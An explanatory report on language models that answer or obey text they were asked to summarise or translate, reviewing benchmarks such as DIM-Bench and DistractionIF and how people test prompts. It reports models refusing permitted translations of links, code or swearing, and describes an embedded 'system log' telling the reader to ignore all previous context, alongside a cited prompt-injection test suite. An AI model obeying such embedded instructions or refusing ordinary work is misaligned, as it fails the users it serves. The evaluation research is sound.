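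Length might explain some of the passages' low scores, because they were much longer than the other inputs. It can't explain all the failures, because GPT-4o translated only 26 per cent of the bias questions, which were nearly as short as the maths problems. To test length directly, Hwang and colleagues ran the translation task on passages of four average lengths. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.31 at 362 tokens to 0.07 at 743, 0.04 at 1,087 and 0.02 at 3,007. The larger Llama model's fell from 0.28 to 0.05. Length clearly made the results worse, but even the shortest passages, at roughly 270 English words, were about as long as many business emails that end with a question, and both models failed on about 70 per cent of them.

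Scores also varied with the instruction. The models averaged 0.526 for translation, 0.458 for proofreading, 0.397 for rewriting and 0.301 for changes of style. Some of the style failures may have been attempts at the right task, because one style was "direct and concise", and a model that dropped some answer options to be concise would have failed the judge's check.

### Three attempts to repair the prompt

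Hwang and colleagues then tried three changes to the prompt, testing them only on the translation task with the larger Llama model. The first added a warning to treat any question or instruction in the input as text and not solve it. The second asked the model to think step by step and explain its response. The third moved the instruction from before the input text to after it.

| Prompt | Maths | Code | Reasoning | Bias | Passage and question |
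|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| With a warning | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Step by step | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Instruction last | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.08 |

The zero in the first row is doubtful, since the paper's main results and its length test both give 0.09 for the same model and task. If 0.09 is right, the warning raised the score on passages with questions by 4 points, which could easily be chance in a single run of 100 cases, and thinking step by step lowered the score. If zero is right, the warning helped a little. Either way, the model failed on 87 per cent of these passages after being explicitly told not to answer the questions in them.

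When the input was a request for code, putting the instruction last lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.08. The model may have treated a request for a function followed by "translate into Chinese" as two tasks to do in order, because no earlier text marked the request as material to translate.

This experiment is also evidence against Hwang and colleagues' suggestion that longer passages are harder because they put more distance between the instruction and the question, making the instruction harder to follow. With the instruction last, immediately after the question, the score on passages with questions was still only 0.08. Distance therefore can't be the main problem, at least for this model.

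### What DIM-Bench leaves open about summarising

Hwang and colleagues left summarising out of the scored tasks because there are many acceptable ways to summarise a passage that contains a question, and a judge model would struggle to decide which outputs followed the instruction. They checked some cases by hand and found that models sometimes answered the question instead of summarising the passage, but they don't report how many times this happened.

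So the supplier can't use 0.051 as an estimate for a summarising prompt. The true figure could be better, because "summarise" is a very common request and models have seen many examples of it. It could also be worse, because a short summary and a short answer can begin with the same words, and the first words often determine what follows, whereas a translation of a 700-token passage looks nothing like a one-line answer.

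The scores may have been lowered by the standing instruction to "Output concisely without any separate explanation", which favours a short answer over a long translation, and by the lack of in-context examples in the prompts. All six models are also old now. The GPT-4o version, for example, dates from August 2024. The scores are good evidence about which inputs cause trouble, but a poor guide to how often a current model would fail on them.

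### Questions without a passage

A question can cause the same failure when it is the whole input. In *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024) took 817 general-knowledge questions in English and translated them into German, French, Romanian and Russian with a dedicated translation model. They then asked language models to translate the questions into or out of English. The models came from six families, including GPT-3, InstructGPT and Llama 2, so the results describe older models.

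Sun and Miceli-Barone counted an output as a translation if it ended with a question mark, because BLEU can score an answer higher than a correct translation. Between 90 and 93 per cent of outputs passed when the original question was in another language, but only 71 to 75 per cent when it was in English. They conclude that the models were more likely to answer a question instead of translating it when it was in English, even though the text contained no instruction to answer. They suggest that a question is more distracting in the language a model knows best.

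The size of the gap is uncertain. The T5 models, some of them very small, were tested only on translation from English, which may have lowered the average for that direction. The base version of Llama 2 raised the same average, because without an in-context example it often repeated the English question, and a repeated question passes the question-mark test.

Later models did much better in a follow-up. In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) gave general-purpose models such as GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B questions from the same set to translate, this time with four in-context examples. A judge model classed 92 per cent of the outputs as translations and 6 per cent as answers. But it also classed 7 per cent of outputs from commercial online translation systems as answers, even though almost all of these ended in a question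 mark. Most of the 6 per cent were therefore probably misclassified, and the language models hardly ever answered the questions.

These models translated nearly every question, whereas GPT-4o, in DIM-Bench, translated only 7 per cent of the passages with questions. The follow-up prompts included four examples of what was wanted, and their questions came without a passage that contained the answer. Either difference could explain the result. The earlier study does little to settle which, because one example made the base Llama 2 models almost perfect on this measure, but the chat versions did worse with an example than without.

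### Stray notes in the text

Business documents often contain requests meant for somebody else. A forwarded email may include a manager's demand for bullet points, and a draft may include a bracketed note requesting a shorter version. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on such notes. Its benchmark, DistractionIF, has 13 main tasks, including translating, polishing, extracting facts and condensing a text. Each input text contains three stray notes, picked at random from a list of more than 40 kinds and worded to fit the document.

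In one case, the model must extract names, places, times and events from an email about a data centre failure in Virginia. Below the email's incident log, one colleague asks for lines of no more than 15 characters to suit a phone screen, another reminds everyone to follow a Python style guide, and a manager asks for a numbered list for the weekly report. The model should extract the facts without following any of these instructions.

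GPT-4o again judges each output, checking whether it does the main task, ignores each of the three notes (one check each), and has the right format. An output must pass all five checks. This makes the scores hard to compare with those of DIM-Bench, because a correct translation with one unwanted heading fails here. In many DistractionIF failures, the model does the intended task but also follows an extra requirement, and in only some does it do a different task altogether.

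Su and colleagues ran each model with three arrangements of the instruction and the text. In the first, both came in one message. In the second, the text came first and the instruction came in a later message. In the third, the instruction was in the system prompt, which a developer sets before the user's text arrives. The supplier's software could use the first or third arrangement.

Surprisingly, in the Qwen3 family of open models with reasoning switched off, the average pass rate fell from 65.97 per cent for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 37.6 per cent for the largest (235 billion). The decline appeared in all three arrangements. Su and colleagues think larger models read more structure into a document, so they pick out a "real" body of text and treat the surrounding notes as directions about it, while smaller models are more likely to process everything as one block.

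To look for a cause, they measured perplexity, which shows how unlikely a model finds a text. For an output $y$ of $N$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right),$$

so a lower value means a more expected text. They took outputs in which the largest model had followed the notes, and divided their perplexity by that of correct outputs for the same prompts. The ratio was 2.24 for the smallest Qwen3 model and 1.30 for the one with 32 billion parameters. The larger model thus found the distracted outputs nearly as natural as the correct ones.

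This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. The distracted outputs all came from the largest Qwen3 model, and the larger models in its family may assign its writing a higher probability whatever task it performs. The comparison also covers only one text of each kind, but a task's probability depends on all the outputs that would perform it.

Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its final output, had mixed effects. It lowered the scores of Qwen3 models of the ordinary design, up to about 32 billion parameters. It raised the scores of the three models with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. Those three included the largest model, and Su and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of design from that of size. Anyone who plans to switch reasoning on to help a model recognize that a note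 isn't meant for it should test the prompt with and without it.

Further training helped more consistently. Su and colleagues generated 2,000 new cases and trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on them with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs for each prompt and the better-scoring ones are made more likely. The reward was the share of the five points that an output met. The pass rate rose from 54 to 66 per cent when the instruction and text shared a message, from 63.4 to 66.3 per cent when the instruction came later, and from 60 to 75.5 per cent when it was in the system prompt. Scores on two general tests of instruction-following rose slightly, so the training doesn't seem to have made the model worse at following real instructions.

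All the training cases used a single message, so the gains in the other two arrangements show some ability to generalise. But the same procedure produced both the training and test cases, so the model may partly have learned to recognise the style of that procedure's notes. Even after training, the model failed between a quarter and a third of the time.

### Newer models

The models tested in DistractionIF included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025. Su and colleagues report that the leading commercial models generally did better than the others, but none was fully robust and their results still depended on where the instruction was. The problem therefore persisted in models a year newer than DIM-Bench's, although the two benchmarks measure somewhat different things.

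*Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?* (Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes put a user's own remark into the pasted text they were editing. The models still did the editing, but they misidentified where the input text ended. A different failure is answering a question instead of processing it, and there seem to be no published DIM-Bench scores on this for models this recent. Scores in the Qwen3 family fell as model size increased, so although it is reasonable to expect newer models to do better than GPT-4o, it is not safe to assume they do.

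### Objections to these tests

The researchers chose inputs that were likely to confuse a model, so their scores are not failure rates for anybody's post. If a share $w_k$ of the input population is of type $k$, and the model fails on a share $f_k$ of that type, the overall failure rate is

$$F = \sum_k w_k f_k.$$

The benchmarks give rough values of $f_k$ for a few types but no information about $w_k$. Suppose, with invented figures, that 4 per cent of the supplier's messages are long and end in a question, and that the model fails on 60 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the rest. The overall failure rate is about 3.4 per cent, far below the benchmark figures. But about 70 per cent of the failures come from that 4 per cent of messages, so it is still worth knowing which types are risky.

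Another objection is that some of the requests would confuse people too. This objection is weak for DIM-Bench, because a translator asked to translate a passage and a question labeled "Input" into Portuguese would not send back the answer to the question. It is stronger for DistractionIF, where an assistant might sensibly put the key points in a numbered list if a manager asked for one in the same email thread. Neither paper reports how people did on the same cases.

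Some of the DistractionIF notes also resemble attacks. In one case, the model has to continue a story about a lighthouse keeper, but a "system log" in the middle of the story orders the reader to ignore all previous context. A model could fail that case because it is vulnerable to attacks, so the supplier would learn little from the failure about how the model handles ordinary post.

Gemini 3 Pro generated the DistractionIF texts, reference answers and five scoring questions in one step. Su and colleagues checked every set of scoring questions by hand and corrected the roughly 2 per cent that had faults. The scoring can still penalise outputs for the wrong reason. In the data-centre case, an output fails if it is a numbered list, but many models would use a numbered list for extracted facts anyway. A run on the same texts with the notes removed would show how often this happens, but Su and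 colleagues don't report one.

Su and colleagues audited 200 of GPT-4o's verdicts for each of several representative models and describe disagreements as rare. In DIM-Bench, GPT-4o judged both its own and its rivals' outputs, but it hardly favoured itself, since it scored zero on three of the four tasks with passages and questions. Judge error might shift the middling scores by some points, but it can't explain an average of 0.051 that the hand checks and the output lengths both support.

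### Fragments, links and awkward language

There is less evidence from ordinary text, and the best of it again comes from translation. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined how eight models handled texts from a 2024 translation competition. The texts, which had not been selected to confuse language models, included news, social media posts, speech and fiction. For between 5 and 13 per cent of them, depending on the target language, at least one model refused, offered several translations or added a commentary.

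That range overstates the risk from any single model, since an input counted if even one of the eight models failed on it, and GPT-4 and Aya 23 almost never failed this way. Many of the outputs also contained a good translation along with the unwanted extras. Models refused when the text was a web address or a piece of code, or when it seemed offensive or protected by copyright. They often gave several alternatives for short texts without context. Given "more miniature stuff", Gemini 1.5 Pro offered two German versions and explained the difference. Given "is was", Mistral Large replied that the phrase was incomplete and asked for more context.

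Instructions can make refusals more common. According to *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), a study of translating social media posts, Llama 3.1 8B refused more requests when the prompt included translation guidelines, up to 8 per cent on two of the datasets, probably because the guidelines told it to preserve profanity. Similarly, a model asked to summarise a complaint and keep the customer's tone might refuse if the complaint contains swearing.

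The closest evidence on empty and unfinished inputs is indirect. In an experiment in *From Single to Multi* (2024), models had to summarise what a set of documents said about a subtopic that the documents did not discuss, and to reply "No insights found" if there was nothing to report. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave that reply 71 per cent of the time on average. When models did not give it, they tended to write a summary. A model that receives a blank message might likewise invent a summary, but the experiment did not test empty inputs.

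*Citance-Contextualized Summarization of Scientific Papers* (2023) mentions that two older open models, Vicuna and LLaMA-CoT, adapted their summaries to the last sentence of the input if it contained a colon or an abbreviation. A colon suggests that more text is coming, so this looks like a mild form of continuing the input. The paper mentions this only in passing, about one prompt template, and gives no figures.

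### Which inputs to suspect

The supplier could pick out messages of the following types from a few weeks of post, starting with the types that have the strongest evidence.

- Long messages that end with a question their own text can answer, such as a complaint that closes by asking what the customer is owed. Hwang and colleagues' models passed on about 5 per cent of such inputs, and did worse as the passages got longer. The scored tasks did not include summarising.
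- Messages with a question and a set of options, such as a survey or a form. The average scores in DIM-Bench were 0.208 and 0.493 for the two kinds tested.
- Messages that ask for a piece of work, such as a draft reply or a list of suitable desks. The evidence is from requests for code, on which the models averaged 0.612, and on which the larger Llama model almost always failed when the instruction came last.
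- Forwarded threads and drafts with notes to other people about format, length or language. Su and colleagues found failures in every family they tested, including commercial models from late 2025.
- Messages that consist only of a question, especially in English. The older models that Sun and Miceli-Barone tested often answered these, but later models with four in-context examples almost never did.
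- Web addresses, computer code, swearing and quoted material such as song lyrics. Briakou and colleagues found that these led to refusals or explanations in translation.
- One-word messages, such as "Thanks" or "Received". These are untested for summarising. In translation, very short texts drew requests for context or several alternatives.
- Empty messages, including emails with only an attachment. These are untested, and the nearest evidence is the tendency to summarise information that isn't there.
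- Unfinished messages, such as an email cut off in the middle of a sentence or after a colon. These are untested on instruction-tuned models apart from the remark about Vicuna and LLaMA-CoT.

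## Why a few successes convince people

Suppose the employee at the furniture supplier tries the summarising prompt on five orders from the morning's post. All five summaries are good, so the employee switches the system on for every message. None of the five was a long complaint that ended in a question, or a forwarded thread with notes to colleagues. The employee may know that such messages arrive, but believes that a model that can summarise an order can summarise them too.

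A language model that has summarised five customer orders may still answer the sixth customer instead, because the task it performs depends partly on each message. The five good summaries mainly show that it can summarise texts like those five. It would be sensible to expect a sixth summary from a new colleague, because a person who has summarised five orders has understood the request.

### Generalising from one answer to another

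Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make such inferences. Each respondent read a question and estimated the chance that a language model would answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey didn't name any model. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, on subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, 492 of which each combined the judgements of at least eight people.

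For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the first answer made no difference to what people expected of the second. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs likely to change people's expectations, and concentrated the survey on those. Given one pair that had changed expectations and one that hadn't, BERT picked the one that had about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a method that used only whether the first answer was correct. This suggests that people generalise in consistent ways. One respondent explained a judgement with "This question is just math, it should know".

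Some of these inferences were wrong. Llama 2 70B, a large open model from Meta, correctly worked out which position a footballer held after a series of swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a second puzzle with nearly the same wording, but it got that one wrong. It also computed an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests where the habit comes from. On chemistry and logic questions, people predicted other people's answers better than they predicted a model's. When they were confident that a person would be right, that person usually was, but their confidence was less clearly related to whether a model was right. The human answers came from only 15 people, so this is suggestive at best. It does fit the comparison with the new colleague, because people have a lifetime of practice in judging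 what other people can do.

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI system's different abilities to be highly correlated, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it. Someone with that expectation will treat a good summary of an order as evidence that the system can also handle contracts, complaints and job applications.

### How a better model can do worse in use

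These beliefs affect which jobs people give to a model. Vafa and colleagues write $t(x, f(x)) = 1$ if model $f$ answers question $x$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. If people choose the questions, and $h(x \mid f)$ is the share of use that goes to question $x$, the model's accuracy in use is

$$\sum_x h(x \mid f)\, t(x, f(x)).$$

An ordinary benchmark keeps the shares fixed, so a model that correctly answers every question its rival can, plus some others, cannot score lower than the rival. Here the more capable model can score lower, because the shares depend on the model.

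In their example, two models both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The weaker one can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people would expect to be easier. A user who tries the weaker model learns that it can only do arithmetic and uses it only for that, so every answer is right. The same user sees the stronger model handle arithmetic and multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do mathematics, and gives it all three kinds of question. If the three are equally common, a third of its answers are wrong.

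Vafa and colleagues also prove that a reversal is possible for any such pair of models, as long as the stronger one gets something wrong and the weaker one gets something right. In the proof, users give the stronger model only a question it fails and the weaker model only a question it can answer. Real users may not behave this way, so the proof does not show how often reversals happen.

A reasonable objection to this measure is that accuracy in use ignores the questions people don't give to a model. For every three questions in the example, the stronger model gives two right answers and one wrong one, while the weaker model gives one right answer and leaves two questions for somebody else. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth $-c$, the stronger model is worth $2 - c$ and the weaker one is worth 1. The stronger model is worse only if $c$ is greater than 1, meaning that a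 wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. That may well be true for the supplier, since a reader loses half a minute when a summary is missing, but a misleading summary could lose the supplier an order.

### Confidence when mistakes are costly

To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared people's expectations with the answers of eight models. If $b$ is a person's belief that the model will be right, and $y$ is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, each prediction scores

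$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how much the model's wrong answers count compared with its right ones. A person with a given $\alpha$ should use the model only when $b$ is at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, so $\alpha = 1$ corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50 per cent and $\alpha = 99$ to one of 99 per cent. The researchers scaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning that people's expectations matched the model better. These are the results for four of the eight models:

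| Confidence threshold | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 (70B) | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90 per cent | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95 per cent | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99 per cent | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models at the 50 per cent threshold and the worst at 99 per cent. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence. This is probably because people see more successes from a more capable model and generalise from them, so they also become more confident about the questions it will get wrong.

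The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the ranking makes it seem. GPT-4 was still the best model at 90 per cent, and at 99 per cent the best and worst scores differed by only 0.013. Each score comes from a sample of 500 pairs of questions, and a simple proportion of about 0.4 from a sample that size has a standard error of about 0.02. The comparison between models is somewhat more precise than that because they all answered the same questions.

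The level of the scores is more striking than their order. At the 99 per cent threshold, wrong answers carry so much weight that a model's score is close to the average of $1-b$ over the questions it got wrong. A score of 0.38 therefore means that, on those questions, people had given the model on average a little over a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly. This was true of both weak and strong models.

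However, the researchers estimated those beliefs rather than asking respondents about each model's answers to the sampled questions. They used BERT to predict whether a belief would change, and then adjusted it by the average change in the survey. Each survey judgement also followed a single answer, whereas someone approving a prompt usually looks at several and can read the outputs in full. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier. The study is good evidence that people generalize too far from successes, but it doesn't show how far the supplier's employee would generalize from five good summaries.

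### Are the easy cases safe?

A prompt that works on hard inputs can still fail on easy ones. An employee who tests a prompt on the hardest messages, such as a ten-page contract, can't safely assume that it will handle short emails. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared how hard questions are for people with the errors made by several families of models. Questions that were easy for people were also easier for the models, but making models larger and training them to follow instructions did not produce a range of easy questions that people could safely leave unchecked.

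The paper appeared in September 2024, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes on easy questions. But even in later tests, how hard an input was for people was a poor guide to whether a model would do the wrong task. In one such test, GPT-4o answered the questions at the end of passages instead of translating them. A contract that is hard to summarise may still be a weak test of whether the model will stay on task if nothing in it looks like a request.

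### People who are new to writing prompts

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied how people without AI expertise write and test prompts. Ten participants tried to improve a GPT-3 chatbot that talked users through a recipe. The researchers gave them BotDesigner, a tool for drafting prompts and evaluating them systematically.

The participants worked opportunistically instead, chatting with the bot until something went wrong, then changing the instructions and trying again. They tended to consider a problem solved once a change had worked a single time, and to conclude that an approach didn't work and move on after one failure. Both conclusions are unsafe because a single result may be luck when outputs vary between runs.

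Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to expectations people have from instructing other people. If you tell a cook to mention the oven temperature and the cook does so in one recipe, you don't check the next one. The study covered only ten people and one chatbot, which is a small basis for general claims, and it used GPT-3, which needed more careful prompting than current models do. But the study is mainly about how people test prompts, and better models don't obviously change that. If anything, people have less reason to keep testing when a model succeeds more often.

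### How professional developers decide

Developers who build products on language models know more about how the models fail, but many start in much the same way. For *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024), Liang, Lin and colleagues interviewed 20 developers with a median of 8.5 years' programming experience. Thirteen of them judged outputs by reading them, and nine ran larger tests with some kind of score. One tested their voice-memo summariser by talking to a phone for about ten minutes and checking whether the summary made sense. Another ran a prompt by hand on three or four examples, then on 50 to 100 cases once they had a proper test setup, and said the larger number gave more confidence.

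A third developer said a prompt can seem really good, and then on different inputs "it's just terrible". The developers knew this could happen, but found it hard to collect inputs that represented what users would send. Some sorted inputs into categories and picked examples from each, or asked colleagues to try to break the prompt.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that practice has changed less than the models have. For *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*, Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers, observed 8 and surveyed 50. They listed 50 things developers need to know when they change a prompt, and checked 72 tools against the list. Sixteen of the 50 had no tool that addressed them, and even where tools existed, most developers found the answers by hand.

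*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews, held between February and May 2025, with 19 people who work on such products. Twelve began with "vibe checks", in which someone tries the system informally and forms an impression. Only three could explain at all clearly what they did during one. Eleven were trying to make their informal methods repeatable, and most of those said they hadn't got as far as they wanted. The paper also cites a study of Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, with 332 survey responses. Teams in that study spent 76.6 per cent of their testing effort on manual tests, and only 36.3 per cent had proper evaluation mechanisms.

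The figures for systems already in use are similar. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) report 20 case studies of agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. In 15 of them, the agent's team had no set of test cases with expected outputs. In a separate survey, 74 per cent of respondents relied on people to check outputs and 52 per cent used a judge model, often alongside human checks. Only 31 respondents answered that question, and the sample leaned towards the researchers' own professional networks.

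Many of the teams without test sets compared versions on live users, collected feedback and monitored the system in use, so it would be wrong to call them careless. In several cases, an expert also reviewed the agent's suggestions before they took effect and could catch a bad output. The supplier's summaries go to the top of each message without review, so a test that is adequate for a system with a reviewer may not be adequate for them.

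None of these studies measured how many good outputs developers needed to see before declaring a prompt ready, or how often those prompts later failed. They show that developers rely heavily on informal judgement to decide, and the developers' own accounts suggest that this judgement sometimes misleads them.

### In defence of the quick check

Trying a prompt on a few inputs takes minutes and catches obvious failures. If a prompt returns the first three emails unchanged, a developer can reject it without testing it on 200. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks are a necessary adaptation to unpredictable systems, and that better methods should support these checks instead of replacing them. One of their interviewees, who works on summarising tools for law enforcement, uses an informal check to decide what to look for in a larger test. The interviewee then generates more outputs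 with different prompts and settings, and asks users to rate them.

Informal tests can also be closer to real work than published benchmarks. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical users. Of these, 82 per cent had tested models informally, most commonly on tasks from their own work, and 86 per cent had met a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The researchers also rewrote coding problems to suit an imagined beginner and had judge models compare two models' answers from the beginner's point of view. One model's share of wins rose from 3 to 77 per cent, compared with 6 per cent when the rewrites weren't tailored to anyone.

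That result supports the informal tester's decision to try familiar tasks. It is also a warning, because the verdict depended heavily on which inputs the tester happened to choose. An employee who deals with orders will test the prompt on orders, while a colleague who handles complaints might test it on complaints and reach the opposite conclusion.

Quick checks usually try each input only once, so they can also miss failures that appear on some runs but not others. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 study of twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment, ran each model three times. Several looked excellent on one run and failed outright on another. Running the same five orders again the next day takes almost no effort and would reveal some of these failures.

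### Losing trust after one error

People can also give up on a system too easily. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a 2015 experiment in which people turned against forecasting algorithms after seeing them perform, even when they saw the algorithms beat a human forecaster. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, wrong answers seemed to affect people's beliefs more than right ones did. In the fitted model, the average chance that a person would revise a belief was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

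A stronger reaction to errors is often reasonable. Suppose the employee thinks it equally likely that the prompt fails on 1 per cent of messages or on 30 per cent. One good summary of a randomly chosen message should raise the probability of the 1 per cent rate from 50 to about 59 per cent, whereas one failure should lower it from 50 to about 3 per cent. The mistake in the 2015 experiment was to keep preferring a human forecaster who had done worse.

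The kind of error also affects how people judge a system. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate if it failed on an easy task than on a hard one. Wrong-task outputs look like failures on very easy tasks. A reader who finds a definition of "pro forma invoice" at the top of a customer's email may decide that the system can't understand plain English, even if it summarised the previous hundred messages correctly. Switching it off could be right if such errors are common or expensive. To find out, the supplier would have to count them and compare their rate with how often staff misread the same kind of message when skimming it.

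## Stating the task and scoring the outputs

The people scoring a prompt's outputs have to agree on what a failure is before they can count failures. The employee who tried the prompt on five orders had only a rough idea of what makes a good summary, and a colleague with a different idea might have scored the same outputs differently.

### Writing the task down

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends test cases on which two experts would independently reach the same pass-or-fail verdict. The supplier's instruction, "Summarise the following text in one or two sentences", doesn't meet that standard. Suppose the output is "The customer asks for the total, which is £1,440." One reader could accept this as a short summary, and another could reject it because it answers the customer's question. The instruction also doesn't cover an email that has an attachment but no text.

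A fuller statement, written for the people who score the outputs, might read:

> 1. The output tells staff, in one or two English sentences, what the message is about and what, if anything, the sender wants from the firm.
> 2. It reports any question, request or instruction in the message without answering it or carrying it out.
> 3. It adds nothing from outside the message and does not continue the message or copy it out.
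> 4. If the message breaks off, the output summarises the part that arrived.
> 5. If the message has no text, or only a link, a file name or a fragment with no clear meaning, the output is exactly "No summary available."

Under these rules, the £1,440 output fails because it both reports the question and answers it. The supplier could have chosen to accept such outputs, but had to decide before scoring began.

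The fixed sentence for blank messages is useful mainly because it is easy to check. Without it, scorers would have to argue about whether "This email appears to be empty" is a summary. But the model can't be expected to produce the sentence unless it is given it. Anthropic describes an audit of a coding benchmark in which some tasks asked for a script without specifying where to save it, while the tests looked for it in one particular place. A model could therefore follow the instructions and still fail. The supplier should either add the fixed sentence to the prompt or have the software handle blank messages before they reach the model.

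Two employees can test the task statement by separately scoring the same twenty or so outputs and comparing their verdicts. Some outputs should come from awkward messages, since almost any two people will agree about a clean summary of an order. If the employees disagree about an output, the statement probably needs another sentence.

### Two questions about each output

Scoring then has two stages. The scorer first checks whether the output performs the intended task and, if it does, judges how well. For the supplier, the second stage means checking whether the summary is accurate and includes the main point. If $T$ is the share of outputs that pass the first stage and $G$ is the share of those that also pass the second, the share of acceptable outputs is $T \times G$.

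A single quality score can hide a failure at the first stage. Sun and Miceli-Barone found a clear case of this when they tested whether models translated questions or answered them. They first tried BLEU, which counts short runs of words that an output shares with a reference translation. The reference translation was "What are some movies still banned in Australia for being offensive?"

| Output | What the model did | BLEU |
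|---|---|---|
| What are some films still banned in Australia for offensiveness? | Translated the question | 23 |
| No movies are banned in Australia for being offensive. | Answered the question | 39 |

The answer scores higher because it happens to reuse more of the reference's wording. It shares three four-word sequences with the reference, while the correct translation shares two. BLEU is a reasonable way to compare two translations, but it wasn't designed to detect whether an output is a translation.

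Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked the two questions separately in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, which tested whether models' responses stuck to a document in the prompt. If only accuracy were scored, a model could do well by being evasive. Asked to summarise why a company's revenue fell, it could reply that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", which is accurate but doesn't explain the fall. Judge models therefore first disqualified responses that didn't fulfil the request, and the final score counted these as inaccurate. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a later and broader benchmark, kept this method.

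Their first question is broader than the supplier's, because a vague summary is still an attempt at a summary. Moving vague summaries from one stage to the other doesn't change the share of acceptable outputs, but it does change the diagnosis. If the supplier wants to know how often the model switches tasks, vague summaries belong in the second stage.

Here are ten made-up outputs scored both ways. For the single score, suppose someone who hasn't seen the task statement rates each output from 1 to 5 on how clear, correct and helpful it is.

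| Message | Output | Single score | Intended task? | Done well? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order for six chairs | The sender orders six chairs for delivery by 3 May. | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Complaint that quotes the refund terms and asks what is owed | The customer is owed £85, half the price of the table. | 5 | No, answers | – |
| Offer to pay early for twelve desks | The customer has paid for twelve desks. | 2 | Yes | No, false |
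| Trade newsletter | A newsletter reports that oak prices rose in June. | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Job application | An upholsterer applies for a job in the workshop. | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Request for ideas for a small desk | Consider a corner desk, a folding desk or a wall-mounted one. | 4 | No, obeys | – |
| Proposal to end a contract early | The sender has written about a contract. | 3 | Yes | No, too vague |
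| Email with only an attachment | No summary available. | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Notice of a late delivery | The sender's fabric delivery will arrive a week late. | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Note with a pro forma invoice | A pro forma invoice is a preliminary bill sent before the goods. | 4 | No, defines | – |

The single scores average 3.9. If 4 or more counts as a pass, seven outputs pass, but three of those perform the wrong task. The correct response to the blank email gets the lowest score in the table. Two-stage scoring gives $T = 7/10$ and $G = 5/7$, so half of the outputs are acceptable.

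Relying on the single score could also lead the supplier to reject a better prompt. Suppose a new prompt replaces the three wrong-task outputs with plain, accurate summaries that the same person rates 4 each. The number of acceptable outputs rises from five to eight, but the average score falls from 3.9 to 3.8.

### What simple checks catch

A program can easily detect some wrong-task outputs by comparing the output's length with the message's, identifying the output's language, or looking for a particular punctuation mark. These checks take little enough compute to run on every output, and they always give the same result for the same text.

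How well length and language checks work depends on the task. A length check catches a short answer given in place of a long translation, but it is less useful for summaries, because most answers and definitions are short too. The supplier's message about the twelve desks has 51 words. The good summary and the continuation shown with it at the start each have 23, the definition has 19 and the answer has 11. A length check would catch a message copied out in full, but it would miss the three wrong-task outputs unless its limits were tight enough to reject many good summaries. A language check would pass all three, since they are in English. It would be more useful for a message in German, which a model might continue or answer in German.

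A check for words such as "we", "us" and "your" is better at catching the continuation, which is written in the customer's voice ("let us know"). But it misses the answer and the definition, and it would wrongly reject a summary that quotes the customer.

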